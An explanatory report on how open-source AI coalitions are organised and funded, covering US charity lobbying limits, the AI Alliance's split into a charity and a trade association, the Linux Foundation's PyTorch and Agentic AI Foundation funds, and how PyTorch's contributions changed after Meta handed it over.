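A nonprofit might publish a free benchmark that tests whether AI models help people plan cyberattacks, while five AI companies pay most of the costs and run most of the tests. The nonprofit could argue that it does scientific research and shares the results with everyone. The IRS could answer that companies ordinarily test their own products. It has long refused charitable status to groups that mainly test drugs for pharmaceutical companies.

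The outcome would probably depend on what the sponsors receive. If they choose the questions, sit on the board and get private results before launching their models, the nonprofit looks like a shared testing department. Its case for charity status would be stronger if independent researchers chose the questions, published all the results and gave universities the same access as sponsors. Heavy use by the sponsors would still carry some risk, because the IRS has recently objected to the commercial value of free software.

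A trade association could more easily run the benchmark as a common standard for the industry, but it would have trouble if its main work became private testing for individual members. The sponsors might then do better to pay an ordinary testing company.

Suppose the $3 million charity has chosen the spending test and spends $120,000 on a report about open-weight models. It publishes the report in the week that a state senate votes on a bill to restrict them. The timing alone does not make the report lobbying. The report can count as research, even if it opposes the bill and the charity sends it to every senator, as long as it presents the relevant facts fully and fairly, including those that favour the bill.

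If the charity spends $5,000 on an email asking supporters to call their senators and oppose the bill, that money counts as grassroots lobbying. A letter asking senators to vote no counts as direct lobbying. Paid advertisements in the mass media may fall under special rules if the bill is highly publicised.

If the report gave only one side and itself told readers to call their senators, the IRS could count the full $120,000 as grassroots lobbying. That would be $45,000 over the limit even without the email, and the charity would owe $11,250 in tax. A trade association could publish the same report without any such limit, but it would have to include the cost in the lobbying share of its members' dues.

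## Separating research from advocacy: the AI Alliance

A coalition that wants both foundation grants and unlimited lobbying can form a charity and a trade association, keep them legally separate and run one programme through both. The AI Alliance adopted this structure in 2025. It planned for the charity to focus on research and education and the trade association on industry and policy, although the same people led both at first.

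### From launch to incorporation

More than 50 organisations, led by IBM and Meta, announced the Alliance on 5 December 2023. In *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, Weiss (2023) described it as an apparent attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The participants included Intel, Dell, Sony, Hugging Face, Yale and Cornell. They planned to develop common ways of evaluating AI, fund research and work together on open models, but had not yet decided how to govern the group. Darío Gil, the head of IBM's research laboratory, told Weiss that they would next form working groups and design a governance structure, which might lead to an external nonprofit.

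In Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems*, an analyst wondered whether the new AI Alliance was an industry advocacy group, a standards body or a collaboration between many parties, and thought it might be all three. An informal group can leave that question open while it handles little money of its own, but the question becomes harder to avoid once the group wants to raise large sums, because its tax status depends on its purpose.

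In June 2025, the AI Alliance announced that it had incorporated as two nonprofits to run more projects and do "significant fundraising" (AI Alliance, 2025). By July 2026 it had 205 member organisations in 29 countries and more than 30 open projects, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*.

The charity's legal name is AI Alliance Community, Inc., or the Community for short. The trade association has appeared under five names: the AI Open Technology and Advocacy Association, the AI Alliance Industry Association, the AI Alliance Innovation Association, the Open Source AI Association and the AI Alliance Association.

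### What each body does

Under the AI Alliance's governance rules, the Community coordinates research, releases AI software, data and models, and teaches people about using AI. The Association handles work specific to industry, such as lobbying and setting commercial practices or standards.

The Alliance has since changed how it divides work between them. On its home page in November 2026, it assigned open data, evaluation, safety research and education to the Community, and advocacy and the building of agents, models and applications to the Association. The Association therefore now handles much of the software development as well as the lobbying. Tax may be one reason. The IRS has refused tax-exempt status to software groups, so a charity that concentrates on evaluation, safety and teaching probably has a better case for it.

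The Alliance does not describe the division consistently. On a help page, it lists agents, models, applications and advocacy among the Community's own aims, and adds that the Association acts independently. A charity may do this, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell which body is behind a particular policy paper.

The two bodies are legally separate but largely share a strategy. One programme steering committee advises on the direction of the whole Alliance and follows the progress of its projects. In 2025 it had representatives from 20 members in industry, government, universities and nonprofits. The two bodies also share a fundraising committee and an operations committee.

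### How a project reaches one of the two bodies

Members keep control of their Member Projects and Supported Projects. For a Member Project, they only have to agree with the operations committee on listing it. For a Supported Project, the Alliance also helps with tasks such as marketing, writing developer guides or red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). If the member running a Supported Project breaks the Alliance's rules on openness, the Alliance can end its support or rally its community to find a remedy.

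Only the Alliance's Managed Projects have to be placed under one of the two bodies. The governance rules list the project's nature, goals and funding model as considerations in that choice. The relevant board must approve the project but can delegate this decision, for example to the two bodies' shared steering committee.

Some projects would be easy to place. A free set of tests for harmful answers, funded by a foundation grant, would fit the Community, while a commercial standard that companies pay to develop for their own products would fit the Association.

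The rules also count a policy paper as a project. The Community could publish one that qualified as research. If the paper was lobbying, the Association could pay for it instead, without using any of the Community's allowance.

The funding model is one of the considerations, so a sponsor may be able to influence which board oversees a project by choosing which body to pay. The published summary of the rules does not rank the three considerations or cover cases where both boards want a project or neither does.

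Project Tapestry, an attempt to train open models across many institutions, shows how a large project can involve both bodies. When the AI Alliance launched the project in April 2026, it made Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner formerly at Meta, chief science adviser to both Tapestry and the Alliance. LeCun later joined the Community's board. In August, though, the Alliance said the Association could raise money for Tapestry. This is allowed, but staff must then track which body's money pays for which part of the work.

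Contributors to a Managed Project keep ownership of their contributions and license them to everyone, so if the two bodies had a dispute, neither could withdraw the published code from the other. They could still fight over the name, the staff and the GitHub account.

### What members pay for

Organisations can join the Community for free, but the Alliance expects them to contribute time, skills or other resources to at least one working group or project. The Association charges dues. The AI Alliance listed these annual rates in January 2026:

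| Member | Annual dues | Main benefits |
|---|---:|---|
| Anchor member, by invitation | $75,000 | A seat on the programme steering committee, leadership of a working group, early review of research, four opinion pieces a year |
| Company with 1,000 or more staff, or major supporter | $50,000 | All working groups, early access to research, two opinion pieces |
| Company with 100–999 staff, or supporter | $15,000 | All working groups, early access to research, one opinion piece |
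| Company with up to 99 staff | $1,250 | All working groups, early access to research |

Two of these benefits, the seat on the programme steering committee and early access to research, could weaken the separation. The committee oversees projects across the whole Alliance, so a company could gain a voice in the charity's strategy by paying dues to the trade association. That influence would be modest, because the company would hold one of about 20 seats on a largely advisory committee. If the research comes from the Community, early access would let companies see a charity's results before the public. Anchor members could also comment on the research at that stage.

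By July 2026, the AI Alliance was advertising Platinum, Gold, Silver and start-up tiers for the Association without listing prices, so it is unclear whether the January rates still apply. Platinum members get a seat on a policy steering committee, and Gold members get a vote for that committee. Silver members and start-ups can join working groups and attend events, but their listed benefits include neither a seat nor a vote. The new tiers separate the Association from the charity better, because the seat advertised for the top tier is now on a policy committee instead of one that oversees the charity's projects. They also openly tie influence over the Association's policy to the size of the fee.

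Members of the Association automatically become members of the Community, but a university that joins only the Community gets no say in the Association's policy. Yet the Association's membership page advertises more than 200 member organisations, roughly the number in the whole Alliance. A legislator could easily assume that they all paid for the Association's campaign and agreed with it.

The dues fund four kinds of work through 2026 and 2027. The Association plans a publicity campaign with media coverage, expert speakers and a statement for the public to sign. It also plans to publish explainers and to brief Congress, the administration and federal agencies. The most ambitious item is a policy framework for AI, modelled on the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce that the Clinton administration published in 1997.

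The Community, as a charity, could do much of this work itself, because many explainers and agency briefings do not count as lobbying. The Association's main advantages are that it can continue when the work becomes lobbying, and that the companies paying for the campaign can vote on what it argues for.

### Who sits on the two boards

In June 2025 the Alliance named Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, as a founding co-chair of the boards of both its research body and its advocacy body. The other co-chair of each board was to be an unnamed representative of Meta, the Alliance's other founding company. Annunziata had led the creation of the Alliance with Meta, according to The AI Conference's *Anthony Annunziata*.

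Meta's seats seem to have stayed empty. In April 2026, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed Meta's representative on each board as "to be announced". By June, the AI Alliance had dropped these seats from its lists, and all three of the Association's directors also sat on the Community's board. In August, the *Leadership* page listed Annunziata as chair of the Community's board and the Association's only director. By the end of November, it no longer listed Annunziata on the Community's board and named no one under the heading for the Association's board.

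| Date | Community's board | Association's board |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | IBM, Meta, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, ETH Zurich | IBM, Meta, Aitomatic, ServiceNow |
| April 2026 | The same, with the Meta and ETH Zurich seats unfilled | The same, with the Meta seat unfilled |
| June 2026 | IBM, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, Aitomatic | IBM, BrightQuery, Aitomatic |
| August 2026 | The same, plus LeCun of AMI Labs | IBM |
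| November 2026 | BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, Aitomatic, AMI Labs | No names listed |

Nonprofit corporations normally need directors, so the empty heading more likely means that the Alliance was changing the board or the page than that nobody was in charge. The two boards no longer overlapped if Annunziata was still the Association's only director, but they still did if some of the Community's directors had joined or replaced Annunziata. A company considering paying dues could not tell from the page who would spend them.

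Meta is probably still an ordinary member, since the Association's membership page still listed it in July 2026. The lists give no reason for the missing board seats. Meta had moved away from open releases for a time before it published Muse Spark Open in October, which may have made the Alliance less of a priority, but that is a guess. LeCun left Meta to co-found the startup AMI Labs, so he does not represent the company.

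IBM has also lost its seat on the Community's board, but it still has other ties to the Alliance. The Alliance's lead for Europe works from IBM's research centre in Zurich. According to the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page, the Alliance held a meeting about Tapestry at an IBM office in New York in October. The change of directors reduces IBM's formal power over the charity, but it may have done little to reduce the charity's dependence on IBM's people and premises.

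Three of the five directors left on the Community's board run or chair companies. The other two come from the nonprofits MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, and Common Crawl, which publishes a free archive of web pages. The three companies are far smaller than IBM or Meta, but they may have interests of their own in the Alliance's work. Aitomatic, for example, led Alliance members in building SemiKong, an open language model for the semiconductor industry. Aitomatic's chief executive, Christopher Nguyen, should presumably stand aside when the board discusses money for such projects.

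### Sharing staff, contacts and money

US law lets a charity and a trade association share directors, staff, offices and a name. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the limits on charities' lobbying and noted that a charity could still lobby through an affiliate. As the Court understood the IRS's position, the charity and its affiliate had to incorporate separately and keep records showing that tax-deductible gifts did not pay for lobbying. The affiliate in that case was a social-welfare nonprofit, but the reasoning also fits a trade association.

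Each body needs its own accounts and board decisions, and should pay for what it uses. Suppose a press officer employed by the charity earns $100,000 and spends 40% of the year on the association's work. The association should pay the charity $40,000, plus a share of costs such as rent. If it paid nothing, the charity would be subsidising an industry group. Any part of the $40,000 that went on lobbying would count towards the charity's own lobbying limit.

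Money can move more freely from the Association to the Community than the other way, because a trade association may pay for a charity's research. The Alliance expects the Association to fund nonprofit AI initiatives, which could include the Community's.

The Alliance has one programme team for both the Community and the Association. Its marketing lead runs marketing for both bodies, and another employee works to attract participants to both. The finance lead oversees both budgets, including the Association's dues and the Community's donations. This arrangement doesn't break the rules. A small coalition would waste money by hiring two finance departments, and one person can keep honest accounts for both bodies. Proper separation depends on whether staff record their time correctly and whether the Association pays its share.

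Under the AI Alliance's privacy policy of May 2026, the Community may also share personal information with the Association when this is reasonably necessary to coordinate programmes, events, members or operations (AI Alliance, 2026). Someone who signs up for a safety working group at the charity could end up on a list used by the trade association. A good mailing list is worth money, so the Community ought to charge the Association if it uses the list for its own campaigns.

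The governance rules and the leadership and membership pages contain no figures for either body's income or how the two divide staff costs. Tax returns are the best place to look. In its full annual return, a US nonprofit must report its income, its spending and its dealings with closely related organisations, including shared employees. If the Community and the Association use the calendar year, their 2025 returns cover only about six months after incorporation. Their returns for 2026, the first full year, will be due in May 2027, or in November with an extension.

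The Community's tax status is also unsettled. The Alliance's 2025 announcement called the Community "a registered 501(c)(3) organization", and its help page tells donors that gifts are typically deductible. But at the end of November 2026, a notice at the foot of its website stated that the Community's application for recognition was still pending with the IRS. Whether donors can deduct their gifts depends on IRS approval and the date it takes effect.

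Young organisations often have pending applications, but cautious donors may prefer to wait for a decision. The IRS may also ask how much the Community's work benefits the companies in the Association, because it has objected to other groups that it thought mainly served their sponsors.

### Arguments for and against the pair

The financial argument for pairing a charity with an association depends on how much a coalition wants to lobby. Four anchor members at the January rate would bring the Association $300,000, all of which it could spend on lobbying. A charity would need a budget of about $3 million to be allowed to spend as much. The gap grows with the size of the budget. The Alliance's 2026 campaign aims to raise more than $100 million for open data, models and agents, and if one charity spent all that money in a year, it could use only $1 million for lobbying.

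A coalition that mostly publishes explainers and answers government consultations would gain much less from a similar split. It would have to pay for two boards, two sets of accounts and two annual returns to avoid a limit it might never reach.

Pairing may also protect research. A university or public body can join the Community without endorsing the Association's campaign, and its researchers can publish through the charity without asking the policy committee. This would matter most if their findings undercut the campaign, for example if the Community found that users can easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models while the Association was arguing against restrictions on them. In a single trade association, the members paying for the campaign would have a direct say over whether to publish, whereas in the paired structure the charity's board or project leaders decide.

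This protection is weak if the same people control both boards, as they did in June 2026. The Association's three directors made up a majority of the Community's five, and all three could have voted on whether the Community should publish a report that hurt the Association's campaign. Directors have a legal duty to act in the interests of whichever body they are serving, but it is hard to set aside in one meeting what they decided in another. The Community board listed in November looks more independent, provided its members have not also joined the Association's board.

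Money could have a similar effect even with separate boards. If the Community came to depend on grants from the Association, its staff would have reason to avoid upsetting the companies behind those grants, whether or not anyone told them to. Grants from independent foundations would reduce that dependence, which is another reason the pending tax application matters.

The two bodies also have joint targets of 500 participating organisations, 10,000 contributors and a network of 250,000 people. Joint targets make sense for a programme that builds software, because a new contributor is useful whichever body they join. They are less suitable for safety research, because a report that discouraged companies from using open models might be valuable to the public but would not help to reach any of the targets.

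The Association and the Community share a name, so if the Association sends a letter to Congress, many readers will see it as a letter from the AI Alliance and associate it with the universities in the Community. Most of them will not have read the help page's assurance that the Association acts independently.

The Alliance could address much of this while keeping both bodies. It could ensure that most directors of each board do not sit on the other, publish the bodies' cost-sharing agreement, and name the responsible body on every policy paper. It could also promise that companies in the Association will not see the Community's safety research before everyone else does. These steps would require little sacrifice, although the last would remove a benefit that the Association has sold to its members.

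### The Open Source Initiative keeps policy in one charity

The Open Source Initiative, a California 501(c)(3) nonprofit founded in 1998, does its policy work without a companion trade association. The website that hosts its post *ATO 2026* (2026) has sections on AI and cybersecurity regulation. The organisation also runs the Open Policy Alliance, a programme intended to give nonprofits and communities a voice in public policy.

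Under this arrangement, one board answers for both the Open Source Initiative's definitions of open source and its policy work, and outsiders know which organisation is speaking. The Initiative's website has pages for its bylaws, board minutes and financial reports. The AI Alliance's website menu lists its leadership, its governance rules and a page about the Association, but no accounts or minutes. This makes the Open Source Initiative's decisions and spending easier to check.

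The drawback is that the Open Source Initiative has to keep its lobbying within a charity's limits and cannot offer companies a separate body in which their dues buy votes on policy. That may be an advantage for an organisation that approves software licences, since people need to trust that a sponsor's licence is treated like any other. The Open Source Initiative still has sponsors, though, so being a single charity does not remove the risk of influence.

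The Open Source Initiative also has two bodies, but it divides them by region. The second, the OSI Europe Foundation, can presumably deal more easily with EU institutions and European funders. The AI Alliance is instead divided into a charity and a trade association in the United States, and a regional lead on their shared programme team leads its work in Europe.

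## Joining a larger foundation: hosted funds, fees and seats

The AI Alliance took about 18 months after its launch to set up its own two nonprofits. A coalition can avoid most of that work by joining a host foundation, an established nonprofit that gives projects a legal home, provides staff, handles contracts and owns their trademarks. The Linux Foundation, a trade association, hosts two prominent groups in open-source AI. The PyTorch Foundation looks after the framework that Meta donated in 2022. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) looks after standards and tools for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using other software. Despite their names, both are funds inside the Linux Foundation.

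### What a directed fund is

A directed fund is money kept for one purpose inside a host foundation, with a governing board that decides how to spend it. Companies pay annual fees into the fund, and the higher fees come with a seat on the board.

A directed fund relies on its host for the legal equivalents of the directors, bank account and tax return that a separate corporation would have. According to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, which includes the fund's current charter, the Linux Foundation holds the money and has final authority over its use. The fund's board approves a yearly budget, but it may not commit more than the fund has raised, and the spending must fit the Linux Foundation's tax-exempt purposes. The board also needs the Linux Foundation's approval to change the charter.

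The sponsor in a fiscal sponsorship is typically a charity, and the people running the project usually decide how to use the project's grants and gifts. EleutherAI offers this arrangement to research communities. A directed fund also has paying members who vote. Fiscal sponsorship is probably simpler for a volunteer group with one grant, while a directed fund suits rival companies that each want a say before they contribute money.

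The Linux Foundation keeps the code project legally separate from the fund that supports it. PyTorch is a "series", or compartment, of a company, LF Projects, LLC. The Linux Foundation's *The Yocto Project Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement* describes the same arrangement for an older project and identifies LF Projects as a Delaware company. Developers run the PyTorch project, and the members of the PyTorch Foundation pay to support it.

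### What a project hands over

A project's name is the most important thing it gives its host. LF Projects or the Linux Foundation takes over the trademarks and sets the rules for using them. The project normally also hands over its web address and its accounts for publishing code. If the developers later disagreed with the host, they could fork the code, but they would need permission to keep using the name.

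The code itself needs little transferring, since an open-source licence already lets anyone use it. Companies that join the PyTorch Foundation keep their copyrights and patents. People who contribute code accept a separate agreement that sets out what the project may do with it, and the governing board cannot change those terms.

In return, the host does the administration. The Linux Foundation takes 9% of the first $1 million the PyTorch Foundation receives each year and 6% of the rest to pay for accounting, membership records and personnel work. A fund that received $2.8 million in a year would pay $198,000. This is probably cheaper than setting up a new organisation with its own finance department, although the fee rises with the fund's income.

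A large fund can also have its own managers. The Agentic AI Foundation has a chief technology officer who works with its technical committee and maintainers to shape which projects join. Staff can therefore influence a fund's direction without a vote.

### PyTorch and Meta's extra votes

Weights & Biases' *The PyTorch Foundation* lists six companies on the foundation's original governing board: AMD, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. Meta promised in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) that a diverse board would make decisions "in a transparent and open manner".

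*The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (Linux Foundation, 2022) made board meetings private unless a majority voted otherwise. For the first year, it also gave Meta 1.2 times as many votes as all the other representatives combined. If only the six founding companies had seats, Meta had six votes and the other five companies had one each. This majority let Meta pass any ordinary decision alone. The others could not hold a valid meeting without Meta, because a quorum required more than half of the voting power.

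Meta kept this majority as new members joined because its votes rose in proportion to everyone else's, which held its share at about 55%. But changing the charter required two-thirds of the votes and the Linux Foundation's approval. On a board with 11 votes in total, Meta would have needed two other companies to vote with it.

From September 2024, Meta's multiplier was 0.8, which gave it about 44% of the votes. On the same six-company board, it would have had four of the nine votes and needed one other company's support for a majority. The charter sets no multiplier for the year from September 2023 to September 2024. Read literally, this means Meta fell to a single vote for a year and then regained most of its advantage, which looks like a drafting error. *The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (Linux Foundation, 2025), as amended in February 2025, still had this wording. Since 14 September 2025,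 Meta has had one vote like everyone else.

Meta therefore gave up the trademark at the start but kept formal control of the fund for at least a year. A gradual handover has some merit, because a company is more likely to donate an important project if it doesn't lose its influence immediately. But the six companies did not have an equal say until about three years after the 2022 announcement.

The maintainers kept control of the technical work. They set the rules for contributions and decided who could become a maintainer, and the board had no authority over either.

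The 2025 charter also extended the fund's purpose beyond PyTorch to other projects in the same community. Two tools for running and training large models, vLLM and DeepSpeed, joined that May. The charter created a Technical Advisory Council to coordinate the projects and recommend spending priorities. The council's chair sits on the governing board. Each top-tier member appoints one voting representative to the council, and so does each project the council has admitted. To get a vote, a new project needs the consent of its own technical leaders, the governing board and two-thirds of the council.

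### AAIF's founding gifts

The Linux Foundation launched AAIF on 9 December 2025 with a project from each of three companies. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Block, a payments company, contributed an AI agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for written instructions to coding agents.

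These companies became Platinum members, as did AWS, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. Agent2Agent, a protocol Google created for communication between agents, joined in August 2026, according to Credal's *What Is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)?* The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts ten projects. The others are agentgateway and Agent Router, which manage traffic between agents, models and tools; Agent Skills, a format for packaging reusable expertise; OpenEnv, which provides environments for training agents; OpenSandbox, a platform for running AI applications in isolation; and Open Responses, a shared format for exchanges with models.

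Membership grew even faster. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, counted 146 members in February, less than three months after the launch. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 190 in May, and by August it had 247. Nalley acknowledges that some of this growth came from the host's reputation. A new coalition with its own untested legal entity would have had to persuade each company's lawyers from scratch.

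New projects apply first to the technical committee of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). If more than half of all the committee's members approve a project, the governing board makes the final decision. A project's owner doesn't need to be a member to apply, and doesn't get a board seat for donating the project. A rejected project can apply again after three months if it has made progress. AAIF has also added a Sandbox phase to bring in young projects before their governance becomes difficult to change.

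### What the fees buy

The PyTorch Foundation and AAIF use the same names for their membership tiers, but they give the lower tiers very different rights:

| Tier | PyTorch: annual fee | PyTorch: board seats | AAIF: annual fee | AAIF: board seats |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | One each | $350,000 | One each, for at most eight members |
| Gold | $150,000 | One for every three members | $200,000 | One shared by all |
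| Silver, priced by number of staff | $5,000–$75,000 | One for every ten members, up to three | $5,000–$75,000 | None listed |
| Associate, for approved nonprofits and similar bodies | Free | One, if the board allows it | Free | None |

Companies must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which costs a large company at least $20,000 a year. PyTorch's Platinum members commit for two years. Its Gold and Silver tiers each get at least one board seat, even if Gold has fewer than three members or Silver has fewer than ten. The sitting board chooses these representatives from each tier's nominees, so the smaller members cannot be sure of getting the person most of them want.

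The eight Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) together pay $2.8 million a year, and each has a guaranteed seat. The foundation lists this tier as unavailable, so a ninth company cannot buy a seat at the published price. It can join as a Gold member for $200,000 and nominate someone for the seat that Gold members share, which Zhong Wu of Shopify has held since January 2026.

Gold members now probably contribute more money than Platinum members. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 new Gold members in February, including Huawei and JPMorgan Chase. Four more had joined by May, and Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo by August. At the published price, those 25 companies would pay $5 million for a full year, nearly twice as much as the Platinum members, but they share one of the nine seats.

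The first technical committee also had one representative from each Platinum company, according to Nalley, who chairs the governing board and works for AWS. The Agentic AI Foundation lists a current committee with the same make-up, with a chair from Anthropic and a co-chair from Microsoft. The board and the committee divide the work between different people, but the same eight companies can appoint almost everyone on both. PyTorch's council is broader because projects and Gold members also have votes on it, and the Gold members choose their own representatives.

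AAIF is more open in other ways. It records its technical committee's meetings and lets anyone watch them. Members at any level can take part in its working groups, which propose solutions to shared problems such as verifying an agent's identity. In February, Platinum and Gold members chaired these groups, but AAIF now lets Silver members chair them too.

### How many votes a decision needs

AAIF's membership terms do not include thresholds for board votes. To show how a board of this size could work, the table applies PyTorch's current rules to eight Platinum representatives and one Gold representative, each with one vote.

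| Decision | PyTorch's rule | Votes needed out of nine |
|---|---|---:|
| Hold a meeting that can make decisions | More than half of the voting power present | 5 present |
| Approve a budget at a meeting | Simple majority | 3 if five attend, 5 if all attend |
| Approve a budget by electronic vote | Majority of all voting members | 5 |
| Change the charter | Two-thirds of the whole board, plus the Linux Foundation's approval | 6 |
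| Remove PyTorch's lead maintainer | Four-fifths of the board | 8 |

If everyone attended, no company could pass or block any of these decisions alone. Five Platinum members could approve a budget even if the other four representatives opposed it. Four representatives could stop a change to the charter, and two could protect the lead maintainer. The Gold representative's vote would matter only when the Platinum members disagreed, because all eight Platinum members together could reach every threshold without it.

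Three companies could approve a budget if only five representatives came to the meeting, and the rules require just 36 hours' written notice. The Linux Foundation holds the money, which gives some protection against a small group misusing a poorly attended meeting.

The AAIF board may have had fewer than nine members for a time. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists representatives of seven Platinum companies and Shopify, but nobody from Block. Block still has a seat on the technical committee, so the most likely explanation is a vacancy or an outdated list.

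### What the board cannot order maintainers to do

Suppose AMD wants PyTorch to run better on its chips. It can ask the governing board to pay for test machines that use them, and the board will do so if enough members vote in favour. But the board cannot order the maintainers to accept AMD's code, make an AMD engineer a maintainer, rewrite the contribution guidelines or change PyTorch's licence.

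The board's power to remove the lead maintainer is the main exception. The board could threaten removal to influence technical decisions, although a four-fifths majority is hard to assemble among competitors. The charter gives it no similar power over other maintainers.

Some funds limit the governing board's technical role more strictly. The Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement* covers an open standard for payments. Under its charter, the governing board has no decision-making power over the project's technical direction, and the board's listed powers do not include removing a maintainer.

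These limits apply only to the board as a body. A company that employs a maintainer can still decide what that person works on, so it may not need a board seat to influence the code. The fund's spending can also shape technical work indirectly, because a feature that it pays people to test and promote has a better chance of succeeding than one that depends on volunteers.

### Whether fees buy control

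The day after AAIF launched, the developer Melvin Carvalho wrote on a public mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body, that AAIF "looks like a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied that fees at the consortium and at the Eclipse Foundation, another host for open-source software, mostly paid the salaries of administrators and managers.

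Cornejo's answer explains why foundations charge fees but not why the fees should come with votes. A foundation could charge companies for membership and let developers elect the whole board. AAIF openly sells influence as a membership benefit. An earlier version of its membership page, *Members*, offered Platinum members influence over the "strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". The current version offers "direct input" on strategy, policy and new projects, and each Platinum member still has a guaranteed seat.

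The Linux Foundation replies that no member can steer alone. Its executive director, Jim Zemlin, called it a "neutral home" for the three founding projects in the launch announcement of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). Judged by board seats, the claim is true of AAIF, where no company has more than one, but it would have been false of the PyTorch Foundation in its first year.

But the objection also applies to control by a small group. Nalley writes that AAIF's job is to keep important technologies from evolving under "the proprietary control of a few companies", yet eight companies hold nearly all the board seats and every seat on the technical committee, which admits projects. Many of them compete fiercely, so they are unlikely to vote together on a question that would help one of them and hurt another. They could more easily agree on something that suits large suppliers and burdens everyone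 else, such as rejecting a startup's project that would replace several of their products. An outsider could watch the committee discuss the project but could not vote.

Companies that want one of the x402 Foundation's 20 top-tier seats must pay $200,000 a year and show that they have made, or expect to make, a substantial investment in the standard, for example by assigning the equivalent of two full-time technical staff. Lower-tier members can nominate someone for their shared seat only if they have made at least three technical contributions in the previous six months. These rules give more weight to companies that work on the standard, but they still leave out developers without an employer willing to pay.

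AAIF could also spread its votes more widely without changing its fees. If it adopted PyTorch's ratio of one seat for every three Gold members, its 25 newest Gold members would have eight seats, as many as the Platinum companies have.

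## Whether a neutral foundation reduces one company's control

Giving Gold members more seats on AAIF's board would spread out the votes, but it would not change which companies employ the developers or earn the most from the software. People use "neutral" to describe all three, so a foundation can be neutral in one respect but not in others.

### What "neutral" can mean

A project is formally neutral if its rules give no company special rights over its name, money or board. PyTorch has come close to this since Meta's extra votes expired in September 2025.

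A project's neutrality in practice depends on who employs the people who write and approve its code. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, studied PyTorch's move from Meta to the Linux Foundation. By their count, Meta's employees made 71% of the changes to PyTorch's code from its release until 2024. In July 2024, almost two years after the transfer, still only Meta employees could complete the last step of adding a change, because Meta ran its own products on an internal copy of PyTorch and the public version was technically a mirror of that copy.

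Ownership of a project can move to a neutral foundation without changing who runs it. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* promised that the protocol's governance model "will remain unchanged". The Linux Foundation took ownership, and the same maintainers kept running the project.

Neutrality is hardest to achieve in how the benefits are shared. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told shareholders that the wide use of PyTorch had "been very valuable for us", because Meta can easily adopt research that outsiders build with it. Meta would keep this advantage even if it had no votes and wrote no code. Unequal benefits help explain why a company might give up its formal rights, but they do not prove that it is in control.

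### How a separate body lets rivals cooperate

*Boundary Organizations* (O'Mahony and Bechky, 2008) examines four open-source projects that worked with companies committed to proprietary software. The projects and companies had conflicting interests but found some common goals, which they pursued through a boundary organisation. This is a separate body that lets parties cooperate while still disagreeing about other things. It helps them manage governance, membership, ownership and control over production. PyTorch's split between host, board and maintainers is one example.

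In O'Mahony and Bechky's four cases, the open-source communities designed their own bodies to deal with companies, whereas the PyTorch Foundation came from the company that already dominated the project. A body that volunteers build to stay independent of companies may well protect them better, so these cases are only indirect evidence about projects that companies donate to foundations.

### The argument for giving a project away

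Yue and Nagle draw on an economic theory about who should control a shared asset. Applied to open-source software, the argument runs as follows:

1. A company that builds on another company's project has to spend money before it knows how the owner will behave.
2. The owner could later change the project in a way that makes this spending worthless, and nobody can write a contract that covers every possible change.
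3. Some companies therefore invest less than they would if they trusted the owner. Economists call this the hold-up problem.
4. Moving the project to a foundation takes away the owner's power to make such changes alone.
5. Companies that were holding back for this reason then invest more.

An open-source licence only partly limits a company's control over a project, because it doesn't oblige the owner to keep future versions compatible with anyone else's products. PyTorch is an unusually clear test of whether a neutral foundation reduces that control. It was already open source before the transfer, so the move changed who controlled its future without changing who could use it.

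The theory also predicts that giving up control leaves an owner with less reason to keep investing, so total contributions could rise or fall.

### PyTorch before and after the transfer

Yue and Nagle collected the commits, or saved sets of code changes, made to PyTorch's public code between April 2020 and September 2023. They identified contributors' employers from email addresses and online profiles, and checked the most active contributors by hand. They then recorded how many commits, if any, each of the 4,138 contributors made in each of the 42 months.

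The paper divided the outside companies into chip makers, such as Intel and AMD, and users, which build applications with PyTorch or rent out computers to run it. Google counted as a chip maker because almost all its commits helped PyTorch run on Google's own chips.

Meta announced the transfer in September 2022, but it and the Linux Foundation had agreed on it in principle that spring, when a few other organisations also learned of it. Yue and Nagle therefore treated April to September 2022 as a transition period. The table shows the average share of each group that was active in a given month, calculated from their estimates. The shares are low because the study counts every contributor in every month, even those who contributed only once.

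| Group | People | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta employees | 1,402 | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Chip makers' employees | 265 | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Users' employees | 304 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| People with no known company | 2,167 | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Activity among chip makers' employees roughly doubled. Yue and Nagle conclude that users did not change their behaviour, because the small fall was not statistically significant in their fuller model. The combined share of all outside companies rose from about 11% to 15%. Yue and Nagle call this an increase of about 25%, but they divide by the later figure. Relative to the earlier figure, the increase is about 35%. The increase compared with people who had no known company was statistically significant during the transition but not afterwards, when the data became noisier.

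How much Meta's activity fell depends on when the comparison starts. Its employees were much less active after the announcement than during the transition, and several of its experienced contributors stopped just before the announcement. But the employees' activity after the announcement was about the same as their average for the two years before the transition. If the comparison starts in April 2021 instead of April 2020, Meta's fall relative to unaffiliated people is about 1.4 percentage points and statistically significant. This may be why an earlier abstract of the same study, Nagle (2024), called the decrease "significant", while the 2025 draft calls it "small".

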